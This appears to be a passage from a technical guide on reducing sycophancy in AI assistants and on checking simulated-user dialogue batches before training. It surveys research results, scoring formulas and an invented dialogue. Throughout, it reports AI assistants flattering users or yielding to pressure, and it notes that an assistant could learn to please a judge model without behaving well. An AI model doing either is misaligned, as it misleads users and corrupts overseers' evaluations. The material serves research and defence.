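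The same tension appears in much stronger models. Shapira and colleagues added a claim to factual questions, attributing it either to the user or to a credible source such as a textbook. Half the claims were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the claims attributed to users, but it also adopted only 27% of those attributed to credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus 5 may be more confident in its own answers. But when the researchers instructed models not to be sycophantic, the models also became less willing to follow credible sources.

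Longer replies may make it easier for a model to learn both to avoid sycophancy and to correct its own mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models of up to 8 billion parameters had to reply briefly, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. When the models had enough room to reason, the two were no longer linked. Pressure-Tune's replies contain reasoning, but the prompt used to write them includes an instruction to open with a phrase such as "I maintain that", which commits the assistant to its answer. A better training reply would examine the objection before committing to an answer.

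To build a balanced set, a developer can collect both right and wrong first answers from the assistant being trained. Some wrong answers should receive a correct objection and others a mistaken one. The developer should vary tone and supporting reasons independently of who is right. Otherwise, the assistant might learn that polite users are right and angry ones wrong. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer should keep the wrong first answers in the context but leave them out of the loss, as Meituan does with failed tool calls.

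### Holding a position without becoming cold

An assistant can be right to hold its position but still treat the user badly. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frustrated team leader who assumes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A sycophantic assistant agrees without evidence. A cold one ignores the frustration and explains that the missed deadline proves nothing. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that the colleague's intent is unknown.

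The FIGS test scores these two failures separately. Seven rules cover sycophancy, including resisting pressure, updating on evidence and keeping praise and blame proportionate. Three more cover what the researchers call calibrated validation, which means acknowledging what the user has shared, representing it accurately and respecting the user's choices. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test sycophancy and 110 test validation. In each, a simulated user follows a five-message plan while adapting to the assistant's replies. A judge model then scores the whole conversation.

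With an ordinary prompt, eight recent assistants failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. In all, 94% of the failures appeared after the first reply, so single-exchange dialogues would have missed most of them. A prompt emphasising accuracy reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its validation failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced the model's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without increasing validation failures. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

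Pulipaka and colleagues also changed the simulated user. The table shows the failure rates of three assistants with three simulators, on 100 scenarios of each kind.

| Assistant | Measure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6-Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Validation | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
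| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Validation | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | Validation | 10% | 12% | 31% |

The sycophancy rates barely changed, but validation failures rose steeply with the strongest simulator. That simulator mentioned vulnerable feelings again when the assistant ignored them, so a detached assistant failed more clearly. The sycophancy rates may have stayed stable because most of the pressure came from the plan rather than the simulator. The two results aren't fully comparable, since the assistants had the ordinary prompt in the sycophancy scenarios and the accuracy prompt in the validation ones. The results suggest that a weaker simulator may be enough to deliver scripted objections in training data, while dialogues about personal difficulties may need a stronger one. But the researchers trained no assistants, so this is untested.

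FIGS also provides little evidence about stubbornness. No assistant broke the rule about updating on evidence, but that may be because the scenarios seldom required a change of position. In a separate check with GPT-5.6-Luna on 55 of these scenarios, 21 conversations passed without one, mostly because the first answer was already right. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge as a reward or data filter, because an assistant could learn to satisfy the judge instead of behaving well.

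Warmth can also obscure a disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies in five languages and found that models often disagreed indirectly and mixed in affirmation. In a study with 300 people, such ambiguous replies sometimes failed to correct false beliefs. A training reply should therefore state its conclusion plainly, even when it acknowledges the user's feelings.

### Disagreement about values

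Disagreements about values have no reference answer, so an assistant may drift towards whatever the user wants. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied ten-turn conversations about conflicts between values such as independence and security. When only the simulated user pushed for one value, the assistant tended to move towards it. When the researchers steered the assistant the opposite way, the pressure that matched its original leaning usually prevailed, and early effects often faded or reversed. They measured these shifts from the assistant's internal activations, which are an imperfect guide to what it wrote.

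Training a model for consistency doesn't necessarily stop moral sycophancy, which means siding with whoever is telling the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%, but its rate of moral sycophancy fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt lowered that rate to 26.8%, but random examples did not lower it.

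The following invented dialogue shows a more useful kind of consistency. The simulated user's intent is: "Your mother left you her flat because you looked after her for six years. Your brother wants half. Try to get the assistant to say he deserves nothing. If it disagrees, insist without a new reason. Then mention that she paid off his mortgage and called it his share. Finally, try to get the assistant to call him greedy."

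In the first turn, the user writes, "mum left me her flat cos i looked after her for 6 years. my brother wants half. he deserves nothing right?" The assistant answers that six years of care is a good reason for the user to have the larger share. It adds that there is also a case for treating children equally, so it wouldn't say the brother deserves nothing, but that the decision is the user's.

The user then insists, "no. i did everything. he deserves NOTHING", which is more forceful but adds no new reason. The assistant replies, "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why his request hurts. I still think he has some claim as her son, though a weaker one than yours. You may give that less weight than I do."

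In the third turn, the user writes, "she paid off his mortgage tho. 90 grand, same as the flats worth. told us both that was his share". The assistant says, "That changes my answer. I thought equal treatment gave him a claim, but it sounds as if he has already had his share. I think it's fair for you to keep the flat."

In the fourth turn, the user exaggerates this concession, saying "so you agree hes just greedy". The assistant replies, "I don't know that. The mortgage affects what he's owed, but it doesn't tell us why he asked. He may remember that conversation differently. I still think it's fair for you to keep the flat."

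The assistant applies the same principles throughout, weighing both care and equal treatment, and changes its verdict only when the facts change. It keeps its verdict in the second turn, where yielding would have rewarded insistence, and changes it in the third, where repeating it would have looked consistent but ignored a relevant reason.

A developer can check for bias towards the narrator by writing the same dispute from the brother's side. The assistant should tell him that he has some claim, but a weaker one than his sibling, and change its answer when he mentions the mortgage. The set also needs dialogues where the third message contains an irrelevant reason, such as the brother's new car, or one that weakens the user's case, such as the brother having paid for a carer. Otherwise, the assistant may learn to concede on the third message whatever it contains.

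## Checking a batch of dialogues before training on it

A developer with a batch of simulated dialogues and a sample of real ones can start by reading them and counting their features, which takes less effort than a trial training run or a test with people. Those can wait until the batch has passed the first checks. The real dialogues should come from the same kind of service and cover a similar mix of tasks. Otherwise, any differences may only reflect the tasks, since people returning a shirt write differently from people asking for a poem. Zhou and colleagues also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to judge it.

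### Read a random sample

The developer should read about 100 randomly chosen dialogues, each alongside its intent. They should read each dialogue to the end because role drift often begins late. Faults to look for include simulated users who offer help, answer their own questions, state facts that only the assistant could know, or accept something their intent rules out.

If a fault affects a share $p$ of the batch, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen dialogues contain no example of it is $(1-p)^n$. A sample of 100 would miss a fault in 5% of dialogues only 0.6% of the time, but would miss a fault in 1% of them 37% of the time. In a batch of 50,000, that 1% is 500 dialogues.

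A text search can cover the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues search the user turns for service phrases such as "how may I help" or "let me check". A fixed list could miss the linen-shirt customer, who offered to walk the agent through the steps, so the developer should add phrases they find while reading dialogues.

### Compare the same counts in both sets

Apart from the counts for endings, the counts below follow Zhou and colleagues' definitions.

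| What to compare | What to count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per message, and the share of messages with three words or fewer | Whether a short message answers the question |
| Politeness | Share of messages with "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | Sarcasm and impatience |
| Information per turn | Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message, and the share of the user's words in the first two messages | Wishes and reasons, which contain no such details |
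| Objections | Share of messages with phrases such as "are you sure?" or "you already asked" | Blunt refusals such as "wrong reservation", and whether the assistant deserved the objection |
| Endings | Messages per dialogue, and the share of dialogues that end before the length limit | Whether the user got what they wanted |
| Repetition | Share of dialogues where the user repeats a three-word phrase more than five times | The same point in different words |

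Zhou and colleagues score each pair of figures with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, $100 \times 2\min(M, H)/(M + H)$, where $M$ is the simulated users' figure and $H$ is people's. For GPT-4o's short and polite messages, the scores are

$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 1.0}{1.0 + 29.0} \approx 6.7 \text{ (short)}, \qquad 100 \times \frac{2 \times 15.3}{49.0 + 15.3} \approx 47.6 \text{ (polite)}$$

The score compares ratios, so a simulator that objects in 1% of messages when people object in 2% gets 66.7, the same score as one that objects in 50% when people object in 25%.

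Another formula can make politeness the worse fault. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* averages $1 - |M/H - 1|$ over its measures. By that formula, GPT-4o would get 0.03 for short messages and −1.20 for politeness. The developer should therefore look at the original percentages and decide which differences matter for the task. Removing the polite words from two-thirds of GPT-4o's polite messages would raise its Dice score for politeness to about 97, but it would hardly change what the assistant practises.

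Counts over a whole batch also don't show whether objections come at the wrong moments. A developer who still has the simulator can check this by having it write the next user message in real conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* does this with 4,000 held-out WildChat conversations, using a judge model to check whether the simulator criticises the assistant where the real user did.

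### The User-Sim Index

The full formula for Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index is

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + E + 100(1 - \text{ECE})}{6}$$

$D_1$ to $D_4$ are the average Dice scores for style, information, clarification and reactions to errors, and $E$ is 100 minus the average gap between simulated and human survey ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100. For ECE, the expected calibration error, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate

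$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$, and $p_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $p_{\text{human}}(b)$ are the success rates there. For GPT-4o, the index is

$$\frac{31.5 + 84.4 + 74.6 + 72.4 + 73.7 + 90.4}{6} \approx 71.2$$

Qwen3-235B has almost the same index as GPT-4o, 71.1, but it scores higher for style (60.8 compared with 31.5) and lower for reactions to errors (56.3 compared with 72.4). The two simulators need different fixes, so the separate scores are more useful than the index.

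A developer with only a batch and some logs can calculate the four Dice averages but not the other two parts, which require people to attempt the same tasks with the same agent and then rate it. The fourth average has a slightly misleading name, because it counts emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in every message, whether or not the agent has just made an error.

### Compare spread as well as averages

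Suppose half of the real messages have two words and half have 30, while every simulated message has 16. The averages match, so the Dice score is 100. The Wasserstein distance detects the difference. For two equally large sets, it amounts to sorting both by length, pairing them off in order and averaging the gaps, which gives 14 words here. For categories, such as types of feedback, the total variation distance is the share of labels that would have to change for the two sets to match:

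$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|p_{\text{sim}}(k) - p_{\text{real}}(k)\bigr|$$

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses both distances in a framework called RealSim. The researchers selected about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS in which people spent at least four turns on one task, and had a model summarise each task. Simulated users then pursued the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The researchers compared the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions: the user's requests, feedback, emotion, personal details and knowledge, and the length, language and errors of the user's messages.

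They tested UserLM-8b and three prompted models. Each prompted model played either "a human user" or a persona tailored to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The last three columns show distances from people, so lower is better.

| Simulated user | Words per dialogue | Messages per dialogue | Distance: messages | Distance: feedback (%) | Distance: personal details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
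| People | 150 | 7.0 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored | 524 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored | 2,102 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, tailored | 412 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

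GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona sent the same average number of messages as people, but the distance of 1.2 shows that the lengths of its dialogues were distributed differently. Tailored personas also made all three prompted models less realistic about personal details. Simulated users tended to talk about their relationships, past and plans more than people did, and a persona gave them more to mention.

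The developer should repeat the comparison for each kind of task. UserLM-8b was the most realistic simulator overall, but on job applications it left out the clients and colleagues that real applicants mentioned. GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve a CV, while people mostly asked the assistant to write or edit one.

The framework's results have several weaknesses. UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, which supplied some of the real conversations, and a 25-word limit kept its messages short. No simulated user could leave before the fourth turn or continue past the tenth, which affects the comparison of endings. The real users had talked to different assistants, so some of the simulated users' extra praise may be a reaction to GPT-4o-mini's replies. Objections are hard to check with this method because the labelling model found only 15 cases of explicit negative feedback in the 90 conversations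 that Liu and colleagues used to test it.

Even two groups of people will differ somewhat. The developer can estimate how much by splitting the real sample in half at random and comparing the halves. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) did this with two groups of 300 human conversations and found that only one of 11 measures differed significantly, while their simulators differed from people on most measures.

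### Train a classifier to find other differences

A classifier can find differences between human and simulated dialogues that nobody thought to count. Meshi and colleagues trained one on human and simulated shopping conversations, and it correctly identified 99% of unseen conversations. The same kind of model was correct on only 57% when it was prompted to judge without this training. The trained classifier gave simulated conversations an average 0.4% probability of being human for each of the three simulators.

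The classifier's training data must include dialogues from the simulator being checked. A classifier whose only simulated examples came from a prompted simulator gave conversations from a fine-tuned simulator an average 96% probability of being human. A general detector of AI-written text could give similar false reassurance.

A classifier can tell simulated users from real ones almost perfectly even if the differences don't matter for training. A simpler classifier that used only words and word pairs was 92% accurate, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most simulated users. The developer can list the words this classifier relies on and check whether they reflect harmless style or something more serious, such as agreement.

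### Try the simulator with a bad assistant

Meshi and colleagues also tested whether a simulator reacts realistically to an assistant unlike those in its data. They had 897 paid participants hold 4,146 conversations with a clothes-shopping assistant. About four-fifths of the tasks went to a helpful assistant. The rest went to one that subtly misunderstood requests, offered irrelevant facts, repeated questions the shopper had already answered and used a deliberately weakened search. Afterwards, participants marked how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration in 16% of turns with the bad assistant and 6% with the helpful one.

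The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to play the shopper, using only conversations with the good assistant, and had it talk to the bad one. They compared this simulator and a prompted one with human shoppers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the shares of simulated and human cases below that cut-off. For the number of words users wrote, the gap was 76 percentage points for the prompted simulator and 15 for the fine-tuned one. For accepting recommendations, the gaps were 20 and 1.5 points. The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people on nine of the 11 measures. A third simulator, which received three similar human conversations as examples before each message, was closer than the prompted one on ten. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite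 and patient with the bad assistant.

The experiment covers one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop. A model's estimates of satisfaction are also a weak basis for the test, since their correlation with shoppers' own ratings was only 0.17. Human observers did no better (0.16). A developer should rely more on visible reactions, such as rejecting a suggestion.

This test matters most for reinforcement learning, where the simulator responds to an assistant whose behaviour changes throughout training. For a finished batch of supervised fine-tuning data, the developer can instead compare how simulated and real users react to similar bad replies.

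### Compare the simulator's results with human ratings

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated users lead to the same ratings of assistants as real users do. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on maths problems and half on writing documents. The participants rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

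The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant with one of three difficulty levels or one of three document types. They measured how similarly the human and simulated ratings ranked the groups using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For simulated users that reasoned before each message but had no profile, the correlation was 0.61 in maths and 0.55 in writing. Adding a detailed profile of the real user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70.

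In maths, the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how they asked for clarification. Describing only the person's writing style had little effect in either task, which is another reason not to worry too much about commas and capitals.

These profiles helped, while RealSim's tailored personas made simulated users disclose even more. One likely reason is that Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation they were simulating, so it described how a particular person had behaved, while RealSim's personas described only who the user might be. A developer who generates dialogues for new tasks won't have a matching conversation to take a profile from, so the correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 may be higher than that developer would get.

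They may also be optimistic for training. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants similarly except two small Phi-3 models, so part of the agreement may come from separating those two from the rest. Training requires finer distinctions, often between two replies from the same assistant. Dou and colleagues leave training on their simulated data to future work.

### Train a small assistant on the batch

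A batch can resemble real conversations and still train a worse assistant. Ai and colleagues' less realistic student, for example, produced the better tutor. Meshi and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Nolwenn Bernard and Krisztian Balog, which found that the simulator most similar to people isn't necessarily the one that best predicts a system's performance. Meshi and Goldman say that nobody yet knows how much realism training requires.

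The developer should train one copy of a small assistant on part of the batch and another on the same number of replies from real conversations, or from an earlier batch if there aren't enough real ones. A third copy, left untrained, provides a baseline. The training runs should differ only in their dialogues, as in Suh and colleagues' experiment, and repeating each run will show how much the results vary by chance.

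A simulator that produced none of the training dialogues should then play the user for all three assistants, because an assistant can do better with its own simulator than with others. The judge models should also be new, as in Suh and colleagues' WildBench test.

This check fails if the new simulator has the same faults as the old one. If neither ever objects, the trial can't show that the assistant handles objections badly. To catch this, the developer can add scripted objections, half of them correct, and have the assistants reply to held-out real conversations. A small assistant may benefit from practice that a larger one doesn't need, so a good result is only a reason to proceed to the larger model.

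### Have people try it

People should then use the trained and untrained assistants without knowing which is which. If they choose between two replies, the margin of error on the share each assistant wins is roughly

$$\pm\frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for $n$ independent choices and a result near 50%. Ten people making five choices each give a margin of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a preference like the 58% that Suh and colleagues found. Reducing it to four points takes about 600 choices, or more in practice, because choices by the same person tend to be alike. A small trial is still worth running for the participants' comments, which can reveal unnecessary questions or stiff replies.

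Zhou and colleagues suggest that people can repeat a smaller set of the simulated tasks, as long as it covers each subject and includes both easy and hard tasks. The developer can then check whether the assistants still rank in the same order.

Even a fairly large trial can miss a fault that affects few users. If an assistant treats 2% of people badly, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, a random sample of 100 participants has a 13% chance of including none of them. If the sample includes one or two, their bad conversations will barely change the average. The developer should test such cases separately with scripted conversations, which also avoids exposing vulnerable people to harmful replies.
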